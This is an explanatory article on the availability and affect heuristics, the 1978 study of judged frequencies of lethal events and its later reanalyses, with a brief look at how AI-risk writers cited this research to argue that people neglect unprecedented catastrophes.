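# Availability, the affect heuristic and public misjudgment of lethal risks: the studies, their reanalysis and their use in AI risk arguments

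## The two heuristics and the claim built on them

The availability heuristic and the affect heuristic are mental shortcuts that psychologists have proposed to explain how people judge risks. People using the availability heuristic judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. People using the affect heuristic judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether they feel good or bad about it overall. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability in 1973. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that people misjudge how many deaths result from different causes, and offered availability as a large part of the reason. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two co-authors proposed the affect heuristic in 2000.

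In the 2000s, writers worried about artificial intelligence used this research to explain why people pay little attention to catastrophes that have never happened. Psychologists were still debating the research in 2024, when Thorsten Pachur re-examined the 1978 conclusions in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*.

### Heuristics, biases and death counts

A heuristic is a way of thinking that quickly gives a fairly good answer, and a bias is a systematic error that comes with it. Yudkowsky (2008) defines the terms roughly this way in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. The error has to be systematic, so when a hundred people guess a town's population, there is a bias if most of them guess too high, but not if their guesses scatter evenly around the true figure, even though nearly all of them are then wrong.

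*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's judgments about causes of death with official American death statistics. Participants had to say which of two causes kills more people, and picking the rarer one was an error. They also had to judge the ratio of deaths from the more common cause to deaths from the rarer one. The researchers scored these judgments by an error ratio, which is the judged ratio divided by the true one, or the true one divided by the judged one, whichever is larger than 1. If one cause kills 20 times as many people as another, judgments of 2 times and of 200 times both have an error ratio of 10.

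Official counts have faults too. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought their counts probably understated suicides, so a guess somewhat above the official figure might be closer to the truth. This hardly matters when people are off by a factor of ten, but it could matter when their errors are small.

### Availability

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) define the heuristic as judging how frequent or probable something is from how easily "instances or associations could be brought to mind". One of their examples is a person who estimates a community's divorce rate by recalling divorces among acquaintances. The heuristic relies on an old law of memory, that repetition strengthens associations. A person who uses it infers from a strong association that the thing has happened often.

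Availability is usually a good guide to frequency. Tversky and Kahneman called it an "ecologically valid clue" because frequent events are generally easier to recall or imagine than infrequent ones. But it can mislead people when something other than frequency makes a thing easy to recall. In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of them very famous people of one sex and 20 of them less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names recalled on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

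Those 80 people may have recalled a few names and noticed that most were, say, women's, or they may have felt that the women's names were easier to recall. The 1973 definition covers both. The divorce example involves remembering actual cases, and Tversky and Kahneman measured availability by counting the instances that people produced. But they also wrote that people don't have to retrieve any instances and can simply sense how easy it would be, much as they can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it.

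Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, split the heuristic in two for this reason, as other psychologists had urged. In availability by recall, the cue is the number of instances a person remembers. Hertwig and colleagues narrowed this to deaths in the person's social circle (family, friends and acquaintances). In ease of retrieval, which they call fluency, the cue is how easy it feels, or would feel, to remember instances, regardless of how many there are.

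The ease with which people recall examples and the number they recall usually agree as cues to how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman gave people seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as Russian novelists or four-legged animals, they could name in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the average estimates correlated almost perfectly with the numbers that other participants managed to name. But the two cues can conflict. A person might immediately recall one acquaintance who died of a rare infection and only slowly recall six who died of heart attacks. The infection would seem more common if they judged by ease, but heart attacks would if they judged by number. Evidence that people use one cue is therefore not evidence that they use the other.

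### Affect

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007, reprinted from a 2002 book chapter) defines "affect" as a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. Psychologists use the term for something simpler than an emotion such as anger or grief. The paper's examples are the feelings that quickly arise in response to the words "treasure" and "hate".

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) describe mental representations of objects and events as carrying tags of good or bad feeling. In their account, a person making a judgment consults the pool of tags for the thing being judged and answers from the overall impression. This counts as a heuristic because consulting one impression is easier than weighing pros and cons or retrieving many examples, especially when the question is complicated.

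Finucane and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic to explain the inverse relation, the pattern in which the riskier people judge a thing to be, the less beneficial they tend to judge it. The benefits of pesticides, such as bigger harvests, and their risks, such as poisoned water, are separate matters, and judging each carefully requires separate facts. A person who relies on affect instead uses one feeling about pesticides to answer both questions. Dislike makes the risks seem high and the benefits low, and liking does the reverse.

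The affect heuristic can also be used to explain how people estimate death counts. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, turned it into a rule in which people compare the dread that two causes of death evoke and judge the more dreaded one to be more common. Slovic and colleagues had already suggested that availability might work partly through affect, since remembered images carry feelings. The two heuristics are therefore hard to separate. Homicide, for example, gets a lot of press and is also horrible to think about, so if people overestimate how common it is compared with diabetes, either heuristic would explain the error.

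### Some statistical tools

The official yearly death counts in the 1978 study included 2 for botulism and 738,000 for heart disease. On an ordinary chart with heart disease one metre from zero, the 1,025 deaths from electrocution would sit 1.4 millimetres from zero, and botulism would be invisible. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A guess ten times too high is then as far from the truth as a guess ten times too low.

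The geometric mean is the average that suits such a scale. For three numbers, it is the cube root of their product. For guesses of 10, 100 and 1,000 it is 100, while the ordinary average is 370 because the one large guess raises it. Lichtenstein and colleagues used geometric means for this reason.

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At +1 the points on a chart lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and around 0 there is no straight-line trend. People's guesses can correlate highly with the true figures and still be inaccurate. If three causes kill 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people a year and someone guesses 10, 100 and 1,000, the correlation is +1 even though every guess is ten times too low.

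A regression line is the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from a set of points. With people's guesses on the vertical axis and true counts on the horizontal, its slope shows how much guesses tend to rise as the true counts rise. If someone guesses 500, 1,000 and 2,000 for the same three causes, the guess only doubles with each tenfold rise in the true count. The line is too flat because the guess is too high for the rare cause and too low for the common one, a pattern called the primary bias.

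A residual is the vertical distance between a point and the line. It measures how far the guess for a particular cause of death is from what the line predicts for any cause that deadly, and a consistent residual is a secondary bias. In one group of the 1978 study, where the line was a slightly bent curve, the geometric mean of the guesses for homicide was 8,441 deaths, less than half the official 18,860 but about twice what the curve predicted. Homicide therefore counts as overestimated relative to other causes of similar frequency, even though the typical guess was far too low.

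Regression toward the mean, which is different from the regression line, is the tendency for extreme scores on one measurement to be closer to average on another. If a class takes quizzes on Monday and Friday and the scores correlate at 0.5, pupils who scored two standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average on Monday will on average score about one above on Friday. This can happen even if nobody forgot anything, because Monday's top scores were partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over. Friday's best pupils will also tend to have scored closer to average on Monday.

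The same thing happens when guesses about deaths track the true counts imperfectly. For the deadliest causes, the guesses are on average less extreme than the true counts, when both are measured in standard units. Hertwig and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the primary bias, and that the same tendency appears throughout studies of other frequency judgments. The line relating guesses to true counts might therefore be too flat even if people used no heuristic.

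Finally, the Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Three heads in a row have a probability of 1 with a two-headed coin and 1/8 with a fair one, so the Bayes factor is 8 in favour of the two-headed coin. Researchers often compare the hypothesis that there is an effect with the hypothesis that there is none. A Bayes factor of 0.1 for an effect then means that the data are ten times more likely if there is no effect. This is more informative than a conventional test that fails to find an effect, since the test can also fail because the study had too few participants.

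### The claim, and three questions inside it

In outline, the argument about AI has three steps:

1. People judge risks by what they can recall or by what they feel.
2. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.
3. So people neglect the risk.

After reviewing the evidence on availability, Yudkowsky suggests that people may tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction in general, since humanity has never been through an extinction. The affect heuristic could also lead people to underestimate this risk, because a disaster without victims or pictures may stir little feeling, and people who like what a technology does for them may judge it safe.

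The phrase "judge risks" covers three different questions, though, and the evidence for the first step does not bear equally on all of them.

One is how often something kills. This has an answer in the death statistics, within the limits of the records.

Another question is how risky something feels. People's answers can differ sharply from their estimates of deaths, and miscounting is not the reason. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had experts and several groups of lay people rate the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that "risk" seemed to mean little else to them. Lay ratings followed deaths only moderately, and dread and the chance of a mishap being fatal explained much of them. Nuclear power was the extreme case, as Pachur and colleagues note, because lay people gave it the lowest estimated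 deaths and the highest perceived risk. They were thinking of bad years, and almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from it if the next year was disastrous. One can dispute that figure (an official reactor study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths), but average yearly deaths do not refute it.

Tversky and Kahneman observed that although every recession or divorce is in a sense unique, people can still think of similar cases. An unprecedented risk has no such cases, and they suggested that people then judge its probability by building scenarios. The event seems likely if one compelling scenario comes to mind, and impossible or nearly so if no reasonable one does. Their example was a film about an accident that starts a nuclear war, which can make such a war seem more probable to viewers. On this account, a lack of precedents does not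 by itself make a risk seem small, because people can rely on a vivid story instead of a memory.

Errors are also harder to establish here. Tversky and Kahneman called the true probability of a unique event unknowable, though they thought a heuristic could still bias people's estimates in a predictable direction. Researchers can sometimes show that judgments are inconsistent. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group estimated the probability of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. But this kind of check doesn't provide a correct probability to compare with someone's estimate for an AI catastrophe,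 so it can't directly show that the estimate is too low.

Tversky and Kahneman offered their remarks on one-off events as speculation. All ten of their experiments had right answers that could be counted or calculated.

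## The 1978 study of judged causes of death

In most laboratory studies before 1978, people who watched sequences of lights, letters or lines gave estimates of frequency close to the real counts. Lichtenstein and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to causes of death, because most people have seen few deaths first-hand and know about the rest from news, films and hearsay, and because some causes kill thousands of times more often than others. The nearest precedent was a 1972 doctoral dissertation in which J. Selvidge asked five people about accidents and crimes. They ranked these fairly well but did badly at putting numbers on them. Selvidge called for a much larger study, and the five experiments of 1978 were an attempt at one.

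### Choosing the deadlier of two causes

The researchers took 41 causes of death from American statistics for 1968 to 1973. The list ran from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to all diseases together, with about 1.7 million deaths a year. They made 106 pairs from these causes. The numbers of deaths were close in some pairs, such as fireworks and measles (1.25 to 1), and far apart in others, such as stroke and botulism (102,000 to 1).

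The participants were 111 students who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's campus newspaper and 77 women from the local chapter of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, participants had to imagine picking a US resident at random, decide which of the two causes was more likely to kill that person in the next year, and write down how many times more likely it was. A printed logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000 gave them an idea of the numbers they might use.

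The students chose the deadlier cause 71.3 percent of the time and the League members 76.8 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both groups usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they often did poorly when the ratio was smaller. Diabetes killed about 1.6 times as many people as suicide, but only 25 percent of the students and 31 percent of the League members chose diabetes. Stroke killed 1.85 times as many as all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke.

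The 2:1 threshold is only approximate, because people also chose wrongly on some pairs with ratios at or well above 2:1. Appendicitis killed twice as many people as pregnancy, childbirth and abortion together, but only 17 percent of students and 10 percent of League members chose it. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but most people in both groups chose botulism.

The judged ratios were less accurate than the choices. Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the geometric mean of the students' estimates was 356 times. Asthma killed 920 times as many as botulism, and the students put it at 1.5 times. By the error ratio described earlier, the median student was off by a factor of 22.5 and the median League member by 17.6. Being well informed helped the League members choose the right cause but gave them no statistically significant advantage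 on the ratios.

Part of this error was the primary bias, which appears here as judged ratios rising more slowly than true ratios. The line fitted to the students' answers gives a judged ratio of 1,002 for stroke and botulism, about a hundredth of the true ratio. The students' actual answer was 106, and the gap between 106 and 1,002 is a secondary bias. Across the 101 pairs without smallpox, the students' secondary biases correlated at .90 with the League members', so the two groups made nearly the same mistakes about the same pairs.

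People's answers were also consistent with each other. The students judged death from accidents to be 26.3 times as common as death from stroke, and death from stroke 10.5 times as common as death from emphysema. Multiplying these gives 276, and when the researchers asked the students to compare accidents and emphysema directly, the answer was 269. The students seem to have had a stable scale of deadliness in mind, but it wrongly placed accidents above stroke, which caused the most deaths of the three.

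### Words and occupations

Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the task with other material to check whether people are bad at writing down large ratios whatever the subject. One group of 111 students judged which of two English words is more common in print, for 100 pairs ranging from "of" and "to" (1.1 to 1) up to "the" and "cork" (6,126 to 1). Another group of 118 judged 95 pairs of occupations, such as registered nurses and lay midwives (1,229 to 1).

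These students did better than those in the first experiment, who had judged deaths. The correlation between the logarithms of judged and true ratios was .90 for words and .81 for occupations, compared with .69 for deaths. The slope for words was 1.03, so a tenfold rise in the true ratio went with roughly a tenfold rise in the judged one. The slope for occupations was somewhat flat, at .84. People began to underestimate ratios between causes of death at around 50 to 1. They underestimated ratios between occupations only from 1,000 to 1, and they did not underestimate ratios between words.

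The researchers concluded that a reluctance to use large numbers could not explain the primary bias. They suggested that experience might explain the differences, because people see a great deal of English text every day, fewer examples of people at work and very few deaths. The deaths they learn about may also be a biased selection.

### Estimating the number of deaths

Someone who says that tornadoes kill more people than asthma might be overestimating deaths from tornadoes, underestimating deaths from asthma, or both. The third experiment was meant to separate these errors by asking for yearly deaths from each cause. Another 74 people recruited through the campus newspaper took part. As a standard, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were approximately correct. The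 researchers later discarded four people's answers. Three had given estimates that added up to more than 50 million deaths, when the true total was about 3.6 million, and the fourth had put every cause below 1,000.

The earlier mistakes appeared again in these estimates. The group given the motor vehicle standard estimated 86,537 deaths from accidents and 80,779 from diseases, although diseases killed 15 times as many people as accidents. They also thought fire killed more people than diabetes, which killed five times as many.

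On logarithmic scales, the estimates followed a slightly bent curve. The researchers fitted a quadratic equation, which did a little better than a straight line, with a correlation of .92 rather than .89 in the motor vehicle group and .93 rather than .91 in the electrocution group. The curve was flattest for the rare causes, which means that people distinguished least among them. On the motor vehicle group's curve, the estimate less than doubles as true deaths rise from 10 to 100, but it grows by a factor of between four and five as they rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

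In the motor vehicle group, the curve crossed the line of perfect accuracy at about 800 deaths a year. People overestimated every cause rarer than that and underestimated every cause more common. The crossing point for the electrocution group was less clear, at around 250 deaths a year.

The estimates correlated highly with the true figures, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warned readers not to be impressed by this. The most common cause on the list killed more than 800,000 times as many people as the rarest cause that had any deaths. Over such a wide range, someone who knew only that cancer kills more people than lightning or botulism would get a high correlation.

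### Above the curve and above the truth

As in the homicide example earlier, the researchers often called a cause "overestimated" because its estimate was above the curve. Botulism shows how the calculation works. The equation for the motor vehicle group, with T for the true number of deaths and logarithms to base 10, is

log(estimate) = 0.07 × (log T)² + 0.03 × log T + 2.27

Botulism killed 2 people a year, and log 2 is 0.301. The first term is then 0.006 and the second is 0.009, so the sum is 2.285. This is the logarithm of about 193, the estimate the curve gives for any cause that kills 2 people a year. The group's geometric mean for botulism was 379, whose logarithm is 2.579, so the residual is 2.579 − 2.285, or 0.29. The group's mean is 1.96 times the curve's estimate (the published ratio is 1.97, and the difference comes from rounding in the printed coefficients).

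The estimate for botulism was therefore about 190 times too high. The primary bias accounts for a factor of about 96, since the curve gives 193 deaths for a cause that actually kills 2 people. The remaining factor of about 2 is specific to botulism.

The table does the same for seven more causes, again in the motor vehicle group. Each curve value is the estimate divided by its published ratio, because rounding of the coefficients matters more for common causes.

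| Cause | True deaths | Estimate | Curve | Estimate ÷ truth | Estimate ÷ curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 | 190 | 1.97 |
| Smallpox vaccination | 8 | 38 | 220 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 380 | 7.6 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 400 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 4,000 | 0.45 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 6,300 | 0.055 | 0.34 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 28,000 | 0.14 | 1.70 |
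| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 53,000 | 0.035 | 0.49 |

Cancer is a more extreme case than homicide, since the estimate was only about a seventh of the true figure but still well above the curve. Lightning, by contrast, counts as underestimated even though the estimate was slightly too high, because people exaggerated most other rare causes much more.

Lichtenstein and colleagues listed botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, motor vehicle accidents, all accidents and cancer among the most overestimated causes, meaning overestimated relative to the regression line. Only the estimates for botulism, tornadoes and floods were above the true numbers. For the other four causes, both groups' figures were too low, except for one that the researchers had supplied as the standard.

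It makes sense to measure errors from the curve. If people's estimates span a narrower range than the true death counts, the difference between an estimate and the truth mostly reflects whether the cause is rare or common, and the estimate's distance from the curve shows the effect of other influences. But it is misleading to summarize the experiment as "people overestimate homicide" when the typical guess for homicide was 10,000 deaths too low.

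### What the standard changed

The standard people were given considerably affected the absolute errors in their estimates. People given the figure of 50,000 made higher estimates than people given 1,000 for 34 of the 41 causes. Lightning caused 107 deaths, but one group estimated 128 and the other 64. Infectious hepatitis caused 677, and the estimates were 907 and 328. Whether people overestimated deaths from these two causes depended on which figure they had been given.

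The relative errors were more stable. The two groups' residuals correlated at .91, which is the study's best evidence that secondary biases are real features of people's beliefs. Suicide was among the exceptions, with an estimate 1.42 times the fitted value in the motor vehicle group and 0.97 times in the electrocution group.

The published residuals also include the standards. Motor vehicle accidents had a ratio of 6.34 in the group that was told the answer, but the "estimate" there is the researchers' own figure of 50,000. That ratio reflects how low the group's other estimates for common causes were, not what the group believed about cars. The electrocution group did have to estimate motor vehicle deaths, and the ratio there was 5.76, so this finding holds. The high ratio for electrocution appears only in the group that received it as a standard, where it was 1.96. In the group that had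 to estimate it, the ratio was 0.65.

### Smallpox

Smallpox caused no deaths, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 88 in the motor vehicle group and 37 in the electrocution group. The researchers left smallpox out of the curves because zero has no logarithm. A single estimate of zero would have made a group's geometric mean zero, so either everyone gave a positive number or the researchers replaced the zeros.

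The pairs in the first experiment avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. Smallpox vaccination killed about eight people a year while smallpox killed none, but only 26 percent of the students said vaccination was the more likely cause of death. Among the League members, 56 percent chose correctly.

People can evidently assign deaths to a cause that no longer kills anyone around them. But smallpox was once a notorious cause of death, and participants may have been thinking of its history or may not have known that it had disappeared from the country. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about how people judge something that has never killed anyone.

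### Looking for the source of the errors

In the fourth experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to find out what the misjudged causes had in common. They asked a new group of 61 students how often they had heard of each cause in the media, both as a cause of death and as a cause of suffering. The students reported whether anyone they knew had died or suffered from it, and whether that person was a close friend or relative. The researchers also counted reports of deaths in the local newspaper.

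Two further ratings each tested an idea. The first idea was that people remember disasters with many victims better than the same number of deaths spread out one at a time, so 13 employees of the Oregon Research Institute estimated how many people die in a typical fatal episode of each cause. The second was that people confuse the chance that a death is due to, say, smallpox vaccination with the chance that a vaccination causes death. Someone who mixes these up will think that vaccinations and asthma kill hardly anyone, because most people survive them, and will forget how many people have them. To test this, 31 students rated how likely each condition is to be fatal, from 0 to 20.

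The estimates themselves were fairly easy to predict. Ratings of how many deaths people knew of personally correlated at .90 with the motor vehicle group's estimates. In regressions that added variables one at a time, three of the eight measures were enough to predict the estimates with correlations between .88 and .96.

Secondary bias was harder to predict and was associated with different variables. Personally known deaths correlated at only .19 with the residuals in both groups. The two ratings of media exposure had higher correlations, between .44 and .48, and the newspaper count had the highest of any single measure. For the direct estimates, only the newspaper count and the number of victims per episode helped predict the residuals in both groups. The variables that the regressions selected had combined correlations of .64 to .80 with secondary bias, accounting for 41 to 64 percent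 of the variation.

The results for disasters were suggestive but rested on very few causes. More than half of the causes were rated at exactly one victim per episode. Of the seven rated at about 1.5 or more, six were among the ten most overestimated relative to the curve. The seventh, collisions between trains and motor vehicles, had the third-highest rating on the list, but both groups' estimates for it were below the curve.

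The fatality ratings did not help explain the direct estimates, correlating at only .04 and .08 with the residuals. They did enter the regressions for the paired comparisons, but with a negative weight, although one would expect a positive weight if people were confusing the two probabilities. The researchers attributed the negative weight to an overlap with another predictor.

These are all correlations, and some could run in either direction. A student who believes that floods kill many people may therefore feel that floods come up in the media a lot. Both ratings of media exposure have this problem, even though different people estimated the deaths, because students at the same university probably share many beliefs about what kills people. The newspaper count doesn't have it, since it is independent of anyone's beliefs.

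### Warnings that did not help

If people rely on memorable or well-publicised examples, telling them so might help them correct for it. The researchers tried this twice in the fifth experiment.

In the first attempt, 52 students judged 31 of the original pairs, 21 of which earlier students had badly misjudged. Thirty of them first read a warning that people judge causes of death by how easily they can imagine them, how many cases they remember, how much publicity the cause gets and what makes it stand out. They were asked not to let such things bias their answers. The other 22 read no warning. The original students had the highest percentage of correct choices on 9 pairs, the unwarned students on 12 and the warned students on 10.

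Even where the warned group did best, its judgments were usually still inaccurate. For example, diabetes killed 95 times as many people as syphilis, but the original students judged the ratio to be 2.4 and the warned students judged it to be 9.7.

The second attempt made the task easier. Participants saw 19 pairs with the earlier students' answers, were told that all of those answers were badly wrong, and tried to improve on them. A group of 29 also read about the presumed sources of error, with worked examples. According to one example, people overestimate how often poisoning kills compared with tuberculosis because poisoning is dramatic and gets publicity, while tuberculosis is drab and old-fashioned. On average, 53.8 percent of this group's answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52.4 percent in a control group of 27 that had not read this material.

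Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded from this that telling people about a bias is not enough, and that one may have to restructure the task. They suggested, for example, breaking up the question, so that someone estimating road deaths would first estimate the population, the number of car trips per person and the chance of dying on any one trip.

The warning would also be likely to fail if its explanation were wrong, because people can't correct for publicity if publicity isn't what misled them. Or the explanation could be right but useless to the participants, because knowing that news coverage is uneven doesn't tell anyone how many people die of diabetes. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it doesn't support the availability explanation and is at most weak evidence against it.

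### Why the estimates were too flat

Lichtenstein and colleagues considered four explanations of the primary bias and rejected two. One was a reluctance to use extreme numbers, which the researchers thought the experiment with words and occupations had ruled out. The other was that the bias came from averaging right and wrong answers. If half of a group says one cause is 100 times as common as another and half says it is 100 times rarer, the geometric mean of their ratios is 1, even though nobody thinks the two are equally common. The researchers rejected this explanation because participants underestimated large ratios even for pairs where nearly everybody had correctly chosen the more common cause.

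They were left with two possible explanations. One was anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust it too little. Suppose someone starts from 1,000 deaths and moves only halfway, on a logarithmic scale, towards the number the evidence supports. That person would estimate 100 deaths for a cause that kills 10 people and 10,000 for one that kills 100,000. The effect of the standards in the third experiment fits this explanation well.

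The other was availability. In a 1966 study of word lists, B. H. Cohen had found that when people recalled any words from a category, they recalled about the same number whether the category was large or small. If people likewise remember about as many deaths from rare causes as from common ones, and judge by what they remember, their estimates will be too similar. The 1978 experiments did not measure how many deaths people could recall. Hertwig and colleagues later did, in Germany, and found a strong rank correlation (.77) between the number of deaths people recalled in their social circles and the true frequency. That result is hard to reconcile with the assumption borrowed from Cohen. The study's four explanations, two of which it rejected, did not include regression toward the mean, which would also make the estimates too similar.

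The case against explaining the results by a reluctance to use large numbers is also weaker than it first appears, for reasons the researchers themselves supplied. Everyone in a group judged the pairs in the same order. The first pair of causes was one that people thought fairly close, with a geometric mean of 4.3 among the students, while the first pairs of words and occupations drew answers of 116 and 265. If people anchor on their first answer, as the researchers suggested, some of the difference between deaths and words may be due to which pair came first. In a 1971 study by J. B. Carroll, people estimated the frequencies of 60 words directly, and the slope was only .58. Estimates of word frequencies can therefore be flat too, and the flatness may depend as much on the way the question is asked as on its subject.

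### The people and the causes

All the participants lived in or around one university town, and most were students. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this might explain some of the errors. Young people come across few deaths from stroke, stomach cancer or diabetes, all of which were below the curve, and relatively many from car accidents and pregnancy, which were above it.

The general pattern, at least, also appears outside Oregon. Hertwig and colleagues gave the same 106 pairs to 45 people in Germany, whose answers were 71.2 percent correct by German statistics, almost exactly the Oregon students' score. In *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, Armantier (2006) found that students in New York also overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. He used American deaths in 1999, with motor vehicle deaths as the standard.

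Armantier tested the suggestion that people accurately judge the risks to their own age group, even if they misjudge the risks to the whole population. An earlier experiment by Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena supported this, but its participants estimated deaths for the whole population first. Armantier gave separate groups of 35 students one survey each and offered $50 to the most accurate person in each group. Estimates for the students' own age group were about as biased as estimates for the whole population or for people in their early forties, although students ranked the risks to their own age group more accurately. When students filled in the population survey first, their estimates for an age group looked almost unbiased. Armantier attributed this to anchoring on the earlier answers.

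Which causes the researchers chose may matter more than which people they asked. They left out causes whose death tolls fluctuated a lot from year to year and, sensibly, causes that people were unlikely to know. As a result, the rare causes on the list, such as botulism, tornadoes and lightning, were all well known. Thousands of rare disorders that few people can name also kill a handful of people each year, and people might well guess too low for those, or never think of them. The finding that people overestimate rare causes of death is therefore about rare causes they have heard of.

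### Sensational events and quiet killers

The study's best-known conclusion concerns the secondary bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues had used the availability heuristic to predict, in their introduction, that people would overestimate dramatic causes, such as cancer, homicide and disasters with many victims, and underestimate "quiet killers". When they later examined the residuals, the causes furthest above the curve were "all sensational events". Most of those below it, including asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease, seemed undramatic to them. They thought that uneven news coverage, limited personal experience and the vividness of some deaths might all contribute to the bias.

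No experiment directly tested whether how dramatic a cause was affected people's estimates. The researchers did not have anyone rate how dramatic the causes were, or sort all 41 into dramatic and quiet ones and compare the average residuals. The ratings of victims per episode came closest, but a homicide is dramatic with only one victim. Pachur points out that the original analyses did not evaluate the pattern statistically, and Hertwig and colleagues describe availability as an explanation fitted to the results afterwards. That description is a little harsh given the prediction in the introduction, but the prediction was too vague for the results to contradict it easily.

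Several causes fit the pattern badly. Lightning is a dramatic way to die, yet the estimates for it were only about a third of the fitted value in both groups. Estimates for pregnancy, childbirth and abortion were nearly three times the fitted value in both groups, a higher ratio than for homicide, though these deaths are hard to call sensational. The researchers counted "all cancer" as sensational, and estimates for it were well above the curve. But they listed stomach cancer as a quiet killer, and estimates for breast cancer and leukaemia were also below the curve. If the drama of cancer raised people's estimates, it is odd that it did so mainly for cancer in general.

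Each of these cases could have its own explanation. Lightning may make people think of survivors, and students may have known more people who were having babies than strokes. But an explanation that needs a new story for each exception should be tested by classifying the causes before anyone looks at the estimates.

Lichtenstein and colleagues ended by discussing hazards that society must judge without adequate statistics, such as recombinant DNA research and the disposal of nuclear waste. They suspected that the same biases would operate there and "may even be amplified", but none of their experiments addressed this. The first bias on their list was the overestimation of rare events, so by their account people might worry too much about such a hazard as easily as too little.

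## Random error and shrinkage as explanations of the compressed estimates

The estimates in the 1978 study cover a much narrower range than the true death counts, and Lichtenstein and colleagues regarded this compression as a bias. Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Fiedler argued in a 2004 manuscript that it needn't be one, because any imperfect guesses will look compressed when plotted in a certain way. Hertwig and colleagues then tested the argument on German data. Gigerenzer's *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) presented the compression, known as the primary bias, as an example of the "bias bias", his term for researchers' tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all.

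Random error explains part of the pattern in individual guesses, but it doesn't explain the averages that Lichtenstein and colleagues reported. Those require something that pulls estimates toward the middle.

### Two ways to draw the line

Gigerenzer models his explanation on Francis Galton's 1880s work on height. Galton observed that the sons of tall fathers were on average shorter than their fathers, and that the fathers of tall sons were on average shorter than their sons. This regression toward the mean appears in both directions, as it does with the Monday and Friday quizzes.

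Guesses and death counts can behave in the same way. With both on a logarithmic scale, one can fit a line that predicts the estimate from the true count, or a line that predicts the true count from the estimate. Their slopes are

slope of estimate on truth = r × SD(estimate) / SD(truth)

slope of truth on estimate = r × SD(truth) / SD(estimate)

where r is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation. If estimates and true counts are equally spread out, both slopes equal r, which is below 1 unless the correlation is perfect.

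The apparent bias depends on whether one starts from the actual death tolls or from the estimates. Suppose r is 0.7 and the spreads are equal. A cause that kills 100 times as many people as the average cause is 2 units above average on the logarithmic scale. Its estimate will on average be only 1.4 units above, or about 25 times the average, so people seem to underestimate common causes. But a cause that someone estimates at 100 times the average will on average kill only about 25 times as many people as the average cause, so people seem to overestimate the causes they think are common.

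This can happen even when the spreads are unequal, because both slopes are below 1 whenever SD(estimate)/SD(truth) lies between r and 1/r. With a correlation of 0.7, the spread of the estimates can be from 70 to 143 percent of the spread of the true counts. Outside that range, one of the slopes is above 1 and the pattern no longer reverses.

Hertwig and colleagues found a reversal. They asked 45 students in Berlin to estimate yearly German deaths from the causes on the 1978 list, after telling them that about 850,000 people die in Germany each year. They fitted a curve to the individual estimates in each direction:

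log(estimate) = 1.5 + 0.057 × log(truth) + 0.099 × (log truth)²

log(truth) = 1.27 + 0.47 × log(estimate) + 0.045 × (log estimate)²

The table applies these equations to some round numbers.

| Number of deaths | Typical estimate when this is the true count | Typical true count when this is the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 61 |
| 100 | 102 | 245 |
| 1,000 | 365 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 7,400 |
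| 100,000 | 18,000 | 56,000 |

The middle column shows the primary bias. Students estimated 45 deaths for a cause that kills 10 people and 18,000 for one that kills 100,000. The right-hand column shows the opposite pattern, in which low guesses were too low and high guesses too high. When students guessed 10, the true count was typically 61, and when they guessed 100,000, it was typically 56,000.

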